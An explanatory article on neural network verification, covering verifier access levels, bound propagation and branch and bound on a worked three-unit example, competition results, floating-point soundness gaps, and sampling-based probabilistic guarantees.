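# Verifying neural systems from indirect observations and by full-state formal verification

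## What can a verifier see, and what can it promise?

Neural network verification aims to establish how a trained neural network will behave, and with how much certainty. It grew out of formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a precise specification. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces that practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number.

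Turing could do that because "factorial" has a mathematical definition. "Contains a cat" and "is a correct translation into Hindi" have no such definition, which is why people train networks for these tasks instead of programming them. Albarghouthi therefore calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for deep learning. A verifier, the person or program that does the checking, can still try to establish narrower statements that someone can write down exactly.

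How much a verifier can establish about a neural network depends on what the verifier can observe. An engineer at the company that trained the network may have access to every parameter. A customer who queries the same network over the internet sees only its answers, perhaps with a few probabilities. If the network steers a drone, an observer on the ground may have only radar readings of the drone's path.

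### A small network with a spike in it

The simplest networks are feed-forward networks, where numbers pass through a series of layers with no loops. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function. A very popular one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, write the weighted sum as u = b + Σ w·v and the value the unit passes on as v = ReLU(u). The output layer does not apply ReLU. In a classifier, the label is the position of the largest output.

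Here is a complete network with one input x between 0 and 1, three ReLU units and one output:

g(x) = 2000[ReLU(x − 0.7) − 2ReLU(x − 0.7005) + ReLU(x − 0.701)]

All three units are off below x = 0.7, so g is 0 there. At 0.7 the first unit switches on and g climbs steeply, reaching 1 at x = 0.7005. The second unit then switches on with twice the weight and turns the climb into an equally steep descent, which brings g back to 0 at x = 0.701. There the third unit switches on and cancels the slope, so g stays at 0. The graph is a flat line with one spike, 1 high and 0.001 wide. Like every function built from weighted sums and ReLUs, g is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks.

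A property is a precise statement about behaviour, such as "for every x from 0 to 1, g(x) is below 0.5". Albarghouthi splits a property into a precondition, which specifies the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which specifies what must be true of the outputs. A property does not restrict how the network computes those outputs. A counterexample is a specific input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. For example, x = 0.7005 is a counterexample for g because g(0.7005) = 1. Every other x from 0.70025 to 0.70075, an interval of length 0.0005, is also a counterexample.

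Real properties have the same form. One well-studied network advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. Researchers have checked the following property: if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, then the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. Albarghouthi, who is among those who think specification is harder than verification, says that such properties take a domain expert to write and may still miss corner cases.

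### Sound and complete

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true. It is complete if it declares every true property true when given enough time, which may be very long. A verifier may also answer "unknown", and one that always does so is sound but not complete. One that always answers "true" is complete but not sound.

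A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because a true property has no counterexample to find. It is not sound, because it would probably miss a narrow spike. A verifier that computes safe outer bounds on the output is sound but not complete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, describes how such bounds can be too loose to confirm a true property, which leaves the verifier at "don't know". For example, g stays below 2, but a verifier that bounds the three units separately and adds up the worst cases gets an upper bound of 1,198, which is too high to confirm this.

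The field's annual competition penalises these errors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each tool receives a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Guessing therefore improves a tool's expected score only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the property when the organisers run the network. This rule is sensible because a single run is enough to check a counterexample but cannot show that none exists.

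All of this concerns the network as a mathematical function. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the machine and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the function but unsound for the deployed program.

### Two meanings of "state"

When a network controls a system, "state" can mean two things. The network's internal state is its weights and activations (the values its units compute for a particular input). The system state is the set of variables, such as position and speed, that determine how the controlled system will move next. Full-state formal verification means a mathematical proof that starts from the complete weights and, if the network controls a system, a complete model of that system's dynamics.

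Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, keep the two apart with separate symbols. For a single agent, one step of their loop goes like this:

- The environment is in state x, and the agent receives an observation o(x), which may leave out much of x.
- The agent's network takes the observation and its own memory h, and produces an action a and an updated memory.
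- The environment moves to one of the states in the set τ(x, a). It is a set because the environment may respond to the same action in more than one way.

The agent here has only a partial view of its surroundings, but the verifier has τ, the observation function, the network and the set of possible starting states, so it can reason about every path the whole system might take. An engineer can therefore fully inspect a robot even if its camera is poor. The literature also uses "partial observability" when the verifier's view is limited, as when an outside inspector cannot examine the internals of a robot with perfect sensors. It therefore helps to check each time whose view is partial.

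### Levels of access

The usual terms for a verifier's access to a model are "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box". In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use "black-box" for sending queries and reading outputs, "grey-box" for limited access to the internals and "white-box" for full access. Definitions of "grey-box" vary. Charnock and colleagues count the probabilities a model assigns to its words as grey-box, as does *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025). In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) define a grey-box investigator as one who has the logs and prompts of a deployment but none of the model's internals. They also warn that real access is fragmented, so an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without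 the operator's instructions to the model. It is therefore safer to name the quantities the verifier actually receives than to rely on these terms.

A verifier can have at most the network's weights and a system model, meaning the equations or rules that describe how the system's state changes. It may have one without the other: a car maker may know its vehicle's dynamics very well but buy a vision network whose weights it cannot inspect.

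A verifier with somewhat less access submits inputs and reads activations, but may not have the weights. With less access still, it sees only the final scores. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the logarithms of these are the log-probabilities. Services that rent out models usually report log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, if they report them at all. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return between 5 and 20 log-probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) treats the number returned as a parameter that ranges from zero (text only) to the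 size of the whole vocabulary.

OpenAI and Google have recently reduced access to their models' log-probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 log-probabilities per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, and only in some configurations. Google offered 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew the feature starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anthropic has never offered it for its Claude models.

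That leaves many verifiers with only text or labels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes querying a model and reading its outputs, without access to its internals, as typical of most current third-party evaluations. But a verifier with this access can sometimes recover part of what the level above provides. If a model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, the verifier can estimate those probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting the outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports doing this with the language model OLMo-7B, using up to 16 samples per prompt. That was enough for the paper's test of where a model came from, which needs only a roughly correct ranking of the probabilities. The method fails on a classifier that always returns the same label for a given input.

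The spike network shows how much each level gives away:

| What the verifier receives | At x = 0.7002 | At x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Label ("below 0.5" or not) | below | below |
| Output | 0.4 | 0 |
| Output and activations | 0.4; units at 0.0002, 0, 0 | 0; units at 0.2, 0.1995, 0.199 |
| Weights | the whole formula, without a query | the whole formula, without a query |

At x = 0.7002, the output of 0.4 is a warning sign, but a verifier that sees only the label would miss it. At 0.9 the output looks normal, and only the activations show that three units are active and cancel each other out. Another reading, for example at 0.8, shows that each unit's activation rises by the same amount as x. The verifier can then calculate that the kinks are at 0.7, 0.7005 and 0.701, and a query at the middle one finds the violation.

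For a controlled system, the verifier may have even less to work with, because it may measure only some of the variables. Bollig (2026) gives a minimal example in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*. A system emits the signal p at every step, and an unobservable error may occur at some point. In one version, the system emits one more p after the error and then r forever, so an observer who sees r knows that the error occurred. In another version, the system continues to emit p after the error, so healthy and faulty runs look identical. A monitor that can output "true", "false" or "?" for whether the run is free of errors then always outputs "?". Even with a complete model of the system, the observer can tell only that an error is possible, not whether one occurred in this run.

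### Four kinds of result

"We verified the network" can mean several things, and they are worth very different amounts.

The strongest is a universal claim, the claim that a property holds for every input or starting state in a set, so a single counterexample disproves it. "g stays below 2" and "g stays below 0.5" are both universal claims, but only the first is true.

A probabilistic guarantee is a claim that violations are rarer than a stated rate, under a stated distribution of inputs, with stated confidence. If inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1, g breaks the 0.5 limit once in 2,000 inputs on average. So "fewer than one input in 1,000 violates the property" is true of g, though the universal claim is false. The rate depends heavily on the distribution. If inputs instead fall evenly between 0.7 and 0.701, half of them violate the property. The confidence figure is needed because a verifier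 who works from a random sample may have drawn an unrepresentative one.

Other claims are about which network is running. Chauvin and colleagues ask whether two services, or one service on two dates, give the same distribution of responses to every prompt. A positive answer doesn't show whether the network is any good, but it becomes valuable when somebody has proved a property of a particular set of weights, because customers of a remote service would then like to know that the service is running those weights.

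Finally, a verifier may have looked for a fault and found none. Charnock and colleagues note that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, so whether a search finds a fault depends on which techniques the evaluator tried. Finding no fault can support a probabilistic guarantee if the test cases were drawn at random from a stated distribution, but not if they were picked by hand.

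Suppose two verifiers must check whether g always stays below 0.5. The first can only submit inputs and read outputs. It tries every multiple of 0.001 from 0 to 1, which takes 1,001 queries, and every answer is 0 because the spike begins at 0.700 and ends at 0.701. A network that returns 0 everywhere would give the same answers, and that network does have the property. Without a further assumption about the network, this verifier cannot distinguish between networks that agree on every input it has tried. The second verifier has the weights, so it knows exactly which function it is checking and has to find that function's maximum. This can be done quickly by hand for three units, but it can be very hard for a network with millions of units, any of which may be on or off, even though the function is still known exactly.

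## What does formal verification prove when the whole network is visible?

A verifier limited to queries can only sample the spike network's outputs, but one with the weights can calculate bounds on them for a whole set of inputs, here every x from 0 to 1. It works out, layer by layer, how small and how large each unit's value can get. The result is an outer bound on the reachable set, which is all the outputs the network can produce from those inputs. If the bound stays below 0.5, so does every output, including those for inputs nobody has tried.

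### Intervals and lines

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute such a bound. The verifier stores a lowest and a highest value for each unit and nothing else. For the spike network it goes like this:

- The unit with its kink at 0.7 receives values from −0.7 to 0.3. ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the unit passes on something from 0 to 0.3.
- By the same steps, the unit at 0.7005 passes on 0 to 0.2995, and the unit at 0.701 passes on 0 to 0.299.
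- The output is highest if the units at 0.7 and 0.701 are at their maximum while the unit at 0.7005 is at zero. That gives 2000 × (0.3 + 0.299) = 1198. The opposite case gives 2000 × (−2 × 0.2995) = −1198.

The true range is 0 to 1. The bounds are so loose because interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the units, so it includes extreme cases that cannot occur. An x that raises the 0.7 unit to 0.3 also raises the 0.7005 unit to 0.2995. Even from 0.75 to 1, where g is exactly 0, interval arithmetic gives bounds of −1000 to 1000.

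Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by recording how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's incoming value z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, ReLU has a kink somewhere in that range, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

On the spike network, the upper lines for the units at 0.7 and 0.701 work out as 0.3x and 0.299x. The unit at 0.7005 enters the output with a minus sign, so an upper bound on the output needs its lower line, α(x − 0.7005). Adding everything up gives

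g(x) ≤ 2000[0.599x − 2α(x − 0.7005)]

which is a straight line in x, so its maximum is at x = 0 or x = 1. With α = 0 the bound is 1198 again. With α = 0.2995 it is about 839, the best that any α can do here. In a deeper network the verifier repeats the substitution from the output back to the input. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, gets the first letter of its name from these adjustable slopes, which it tunes by gradient ascent.

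A bound of 839 is still useless for a function that never exceeds 1. The looseness comes only from units that could be either on or off over the interval. For x between 0.75 and 1, all three units are always on, so no enclosure is needed. The x terms cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.

Zonotopes achieve the same cancellation by writing every value as a centre plus multiples of shared terms that each range from −1 to 1. For x between 0.75 and 1, x is written as 0.875 + 0.125e, where e is a shared term. All three units contain the same 0.125e, which cancels in the output. Albarghouthi notes that in practice verifiers limit the number of shared terms, because the computation slows as they accumulate.

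### Branch and bound

Since the trouble comes from units that might be on or off, a verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with a given unit off and one with it on. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called branch and bound, as the basis of most modern verifiers. The verifier recomputes bounds for each case. If the bounds prove the property, that case is finished. If they lead to an input that violates the property, the whole search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits the case again on another undecided unit.

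For "g stays below 0.5", the search can run as follows:

1. On the full range the bound is 839, which decides nothing. Split on the unit at 0.7.
2. If that unit is off, x is at most 0.7. The other two units are then off as well, so g is 0 and the case is closed.
3. If it is on, x is at least 0.7. Recomputing the lines gives an upper bound of about 1.997. This is much better than 839 but still above 0.5, so split on the unit at 0.7005.
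4. If that unit is off, x lies between 0.7 and 0.7005 and g is 2000(x − 0.7). The maximum is 1, at x = 0.7005. Running the network on this input confirms the violation.

A split at the last kink, 0.701, covers the rest of the range and proves that the exact maximum is 1. The weaker property from the previous section, "g stays below 2", needed only the first split, because 1.997 is below 2.

Three units have eight combinations of on and off, but only four are possible here. For instance, the 0.7005 unit can't be on while the 0.7 unit is off, because x would have to be above 0.7005 and below 0.7. A verifier can store such a conflict as a logical rule, and a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions is satisfiable) can then discard every later case that contains it. Elsaleh and colleagues carry these rules over from one question to the next. This is safe if the next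 question concerns the same network and its sets of inputs and bad outputs lie inside the old ones, since an impossible combination stays impossible under stricter conditions. Finding how far an input can move before its label changes involves a series of such questions. Reusing the rules made the verifier Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

### Why it is hard in general

The spike network has a single input, so n kinks cut its input range into at most n + 1 pieces. With many inputs and layers, the number of feasible combinations can grow exponentially. Probably no algorithm can always avoid this, because deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is quick, but every known general method for finding a violating one takes exponential time in the worst case.

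The proof works by disguising a logic puzzle as a network. In the 3-SAT problem, one has a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C" and must decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can encode this:

- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- The clause above becomes the unit ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
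- Inputs may also lie between 0 and 1, so for each variable two more units compute ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1). On that range, the difference is 0 only when A is exactly 0 or 1.

One output is 1 minus the sum of the clause units, and the other is the sum of the differences. Determining whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is 0 solves the puzzle. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. The competition has a benchmark of this kind, with 100 random formulas of up to 100 variables. Its designer knows all the answers in advance and uses them to find bugs in verifiers.

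NP-completeness concerns the worst case. In a trained network, many units are always on or always off across a small set of inputs, so the verifier never needs to split on them. The number of units it may still need to split on depends a lot on how the network was trained and how large the set of inputs is.

Some complete verifiers hand the search to a general-purpose solver. An SMT solver combines logical search over the on/off choices with reasoning about linear inequalities. A mixed-integer solver treats each choice as a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and describes a unit with incoming value z and outgoing value a by four inequalities:

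a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ud, a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces a = z, and setting d = 0 forces a = 0. Allowing fractional values of d gives an ordinary linear program, whose maximum for the spike network is the same 839 as before. The solver then branches on d and can add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove fractional solutions without removing any where d is 0 or 1. This gives the function's exact maximum.

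This kind of verification is slow and sometimes less trustworthy. Szász and colleagues warn that sophisticated solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness. They also write that the usual way to speed up verification is to run bound propagation first, so that fewer units need a d. α,β-CROWN uses the mixed-integer formulation only for smaller networks. For larger ones, it runs branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU), with the split conditions built into the linear bounds.

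### What the tools can prove in 2026

The annual competition is the best guide to what these methods can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools. A year later there were thirteen, and α,β-CROWN won both times. Ladner and colleagues report that the regular track of the 2026 edition had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 tasks. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Time limits were short, for example 20 seconds for a sentence classifier, 116 seconds for the aircraft collision networks and 480 seconds for traffic signs.

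The smallest network, from the benchmark of 3-SAT formulas, has about 100 parameters, and one with 275 concerns the stability of a controlled drone. The collision networks each have 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLU units. Most image classifiers in the competition have between about 100,000 and 8 million parameters, but one, VGG-16, has 138 million. Some VGG-16 tasks allow changes to just one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

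For images, the property to be proved is usually local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of a given picture by at most a small amount ε. Many tasks use an ε of 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two steps on the usual brightness scale. Such a proof covers a huge number of images that all look the same to a person, but it doesn't cover other pictures.

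These are the regular-track results. A wrong answer here includes a claimed violation without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
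| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner solved 94% of the tasks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that tries an attack and then linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%, so many of the tasks are now easy. Vibecheck came second without a recorded error. Its two developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months.

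Agate's developer introduced a bug at the last minute that corrupted the tool's counterexamples, which explains at least part of its 955 recorded errors. A low error count is only limited evidence that a tool is sound, because the organisers notice that a tool has wrongly declared a property true only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and declares the property true if none of them violates it. Its developer calls these answers unsound, yet the tool received credit for 204 properties and had only two recorded errors. For large networks, NNV can also replace proof with conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

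The 94% figure also doesn't predict how often a verifier will succeed on an engineer's own questions, because proposers choose tasks near the edge of what the tools can do. One of the 2026 benchmarks, proposed by Konstantin Kaulen, came from a larger set of tasks. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness tasks for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, or about 5%, after using almost 35 days of computing time. These networks were also unusually easy to verify, because they had been trained to have tight bounds.

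The timeout rate varied between 1.3% and 14.3%. It was highest for a widened network for small colour images at ε = 2/255. This network labelled more images correctly than its narrower version (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier certified fewer images (60.3% against 66.0%) and timed out more than twice as often (on 1,433 tasks against 658). We can't tell from these figures whether the widened network is less robust or only harder to verify, because there were enough timeouts to account for the whole gap in certified images.

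### How far the proofs reach for language models

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input and pass the result through a softmax, so the function isn't piecewise linear. Splitting the problem into cases by whether each unit is on or off therefore doesn't make these layers linear, and the bounds stay loose.

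The competition's transformer benchmark reflects this. It contains two image classifiers with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and both label only about 60% of clean images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, made the networks shallow and narrow on purpose and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. Frontier language models are many orders of magnitude larger.

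GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is the usual next target. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters. Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify parts of it in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study simplified networks that researchers fit to a layer to find features humans can understand. For a given sentence, they enclose all the ways to replace words with synonyms in a continuous set. The verifier then proves, for one layer at a time, a bound on how far the simplified network can deviate over that set from what it is supposed to reproduce. Retraining the simplified network using the verifier during training reduced the proven bound at layer 6 by about 90%.

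But these proofs do not yet connect from one layer to the next. To cover the whole model, the verifier would have to push the original set of sentences through every layer, and Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They therefore run sample sentences through GPT-2 and build a new set at each layer around the observed values. A sentence outside the sample may produce values outside that set. They plan to verify the model block by block and show that every possible output of one block lies within the set assumed for the next. The sets for layer 6 are currently about five times too small for this.

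Another obstacle, which better tools will not remove, is that the network may not have the property being verified. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases. In those cases, no sound verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same for every synonym.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further in one respect by checking next-word predictions through all twelve blocks of GPT-2 and across its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At a perturbation size of 0.002 and with a safety multiplier of 2.0, it certifies 40% of 50 samples. A multiplier of 1.5 would have certified 54%, but the larger value was needed to eliminate false certificates. With 2.0, no false certificate appeared in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model. This is encouraging, but if the absence of errors depends on a multiplier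 chosen by testing, the result is statistical evidence and not yet a proof in the sense used here.

Researchers are trying several ways to verify larger networks. Standard implementations of bound propagation need to fit all the weights and all the coefficients of the enclosing lines in the memory of one GPU. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread them over several GPUs, using methods that AI companies developed for training large models. The added memory makes room for larger networks, but it doesn't stop the bounds from getting looser with every layer. The subtitle of the NeuralSAT team's 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, describes a step towards zonotope-like bounds for large GPT models. Other researchers try to shorten the proof by first working out how a transformer arrives at its answers, an approach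 known as compact proofs.

### The program is not the function

The deployed program rounds because it uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so even the order of additions can change a result. Double precision has 53 significant binary digits, so above 2⁵³ it can represent only even whole numbers. If the machine computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ and gets 0. Computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead requires no rounding and gives 1.

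A unit in a large network adds up thousands of products, and parallel hardware may add them in a different order each time. Because of rounding, the order can change the sum, so the deployed network can produce different outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should prove the property for all of these outputs. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the proof then applies to the real-number function rather than the deployed network. They built networks whose behavior depends on the machine and software running them, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs.

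That scenario requires an attacker who controls the weights and knows a good deal about where the network will run. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) suggests that rounding matters less without one. It examines a certifier that relies on a network's Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast its outputs can change. If the winning label leads every other by more than L × ε, no input within distance ε can change the label. The spike network, for example, never changes faster than 2,000 per unit of x, so an output of 0 at x = 0.9 rules out an output of 0.5 anywhere within 0.00025 of that point. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found certificates that rounding made false, but only at distances of around a millionth or less. At the distances people care about, Murray searched real images and found none.

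An adversary who controls the weights, however, can make the certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray showed this with altered versions of the three classifiers that had almost the same accuracy as the originals. The search refuted 0.25% of the certificates for handwritten digits and 7.9% of those for colour photographs. The true shares may be higher because the search was not exhaustive. The certifier was itself formally verified and made no arithmetic errors. But its proof assumed that the network computes with real numbers, and networks in use compute with finite precision.

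Researchers have proposed several repairs. The most modest is to agree on a reference environment. In 2026 the competition's organisers began to judge every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, on a CPU. They also began to require that the input meet the precondition exactly. Earlier editions had accepted inputs that met it only approximately, so in principle one tool could be right to report a counterexample to a property that another had correctly proved. If the output falls short of a violation by less than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its answer cannot count against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because a borderline case may still give a different result on another machine. For a deployed product, a fixed environment helps only if the customer uses it too.

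A more thorough repair is to include rounding in the proof. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within ε. The winning label must lead by enough to cover both the change allowed by the Lipschitz constant and the rounding error. The check takes milliseconds and rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It also rejected a few valid certificates, and more on colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment restored most of them. Murray proved the underlying theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is an unverified Python program. The certifier handles fully connected networks with activations such as ReLU that introduce no rounding of their own, and it assumes that the machine follows the standard rounding rules. Szász and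 colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, in which rounding errors have a known limit from the start.

Finally, verifiers are programs and have bugs. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that a tool has to support a claimed violation with a counterexample, but gives no evidence when it claims that the property holds. Typical verifiers have over 20,000 lines of code, and there are several reports of tools declaring unsafe networks safe. The remedy is for the verifier to output its proof so that a much smaller program can check it. For "g stays below 2", the proof could list the four stretches between the kinks with their maxima of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The checker only needs to confirm that the stretches cover everything from 0 to 1 and that each maximum is right. For a large network the list may be very long, because it has to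 include every case the search closed. Such proofs guard against mistakes in the verifier, but they cover rounding in the deployed network only if the proof rules account for it.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even if all of these repairs succeed and a verifier proves a property of the exact program that runs, the proof still depends on the precondition and postcondition that somebody wrote. For a controlled system, it also depends on the system model.

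Three of the competition's benchmarks show how much a system model can leave out, even when the verifier has complete access to it. The first involves proving that a neural controller keeps a drone stable. Most verifiers can't handle the trigonometry in a drone's equations of motion, so the proposers trained a small ReLU network to approximate the drone and used that instead. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilises the approximation. The second concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. No one can write down the set of all images a camera might take, so a second neural network generates them from the aircraft's position and two numbers that stand for everything else in the environment. The third concerns safety certificates, which are functions closely related to the barrier certificates of control theory, for systems with only two to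 six state variables.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson criticises proposals to use proofs against large-scale dangers from AI. His central point is that a proof gives certainty about symbols, and about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it. The dangers people worry about most, such as an AI that helps someone create a pathogen, involve human bodies and whole societies, and nobody has models of these precise enough to support a strong proof. Even with such a model, one would need far more detailed measurements of the starting conditions than anyone can collect. The specification has a similar problem, because "harm", like "contains a cat", has no mathematical definition.

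The best-known proposal of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. In their framework, a verifier proves that the AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. Its advocates therefore do not promise certainty about the world itself, but they argue that a world model can be useful without being complete. The model may represent what is unknown by allowing a set of outcomes, like τ(x, a) in the previous section, or by using probabilities. During operation, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple fallback if they diverge.

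This is a reasonable answer to the objection that proofs about the physical world are impossible, because it claims less, but it doesn't settle how far the approach extends. A model that allows more outcomes is more likely to include the one that occurs, but it also loosens every bound, and if it allows too many, the verifier can prove nothing of interest. A model of an aircraft can probably allow enough outcomes and still support useful proofs, because engineers know the physics and can state the danger in feet and seconds. Nobody has yet written a convincing postcondition for "this advice does no serious harm" for an assistant that answers questions from the public.

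## What can sampled inputs and outputs guarantee?

A verifier without the network's weights or a system model has no formula to bound, but can still run the system on random inputs and record the outputs. Someone who has the weights may do the same if the network is too large for the previous section's proof methods. Random sampling can support probabilistic guarantees, the simplest of which takes one line of algebra to derive.

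### A clean sample

Suppose that a fraction p of inputs violates the property. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean sample is therefore unlikely unless p is small. For a bound with 95% confidence, set the chance of a clean sample to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If the true failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) or higher, a random sample of n inputs will be free of failures at most 5% of the time. So a verifier that claims the rate is below this bound only after a clean sample makes a false claim in at most 5% of attempts. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

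When inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, one in 2,000 breaks the spike network's 0.5 limit. A sample of 1,000 therefore has a 61% chance (0.9995^1000) of containing no violations, so the verifier will probably miss the fault. The resulting claim that fewer than 0.3% of inputs break the limit is still true, because the actual rate is 0.05%. Finding the fault with 95% probability would take 5,990 inputs.

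The 61% holds for someone who already knows that the rate is 0.05%. The 95% confidence requires no such knowledge, but it describes how often the procedure gives a wrong result over many repetitions, not the probability that this network is fine. The inputs must also be independent random draws, so the 1,001 evenly spaced queries in the first section give no bound. The guarantee is also lost if a verifier discards samples with violations and redraws until one is clean, or if a developer retrains a network to fix the faults that a sample exposed and then certifies it with the same sample.

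The bound also holds only for the distribution of the test inputs. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in the test, the violation rate can grow at most k-fold. For k = 2, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. But if the spike network only receives inputs between 0.7 and 0.701 in use, these are 1,000 times as likely as in the test, and the test guarantees nothing because 1,000 times 0.3% is more than 100%.

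When the sample contains violations, the verifier has to estimate their rate, which takes many more samples than a clean-sample test. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025), the number of samples grows with 1/ε for a clean-sample test of whether a rate is below ε, but with 1/ε² for an estimate with an error of at most ε. By a standard formula, n ≥ ln(2/0.05)/(2ε²), estimating a rate to within 0.3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 205,000 samples, compared with 1,000 for the clean-sample bound of 0.3%.

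*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme case. Deciding by direct estimation whether a violation rate is below 10%, with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, requires over 55 million samples. For a large image classifier, this would take more than 1,083 hours on a GPU. Their tool, PROVERO, tests easier thresholds along the way, so it can stop early and use fewer samples if the true rate is far from 10%.

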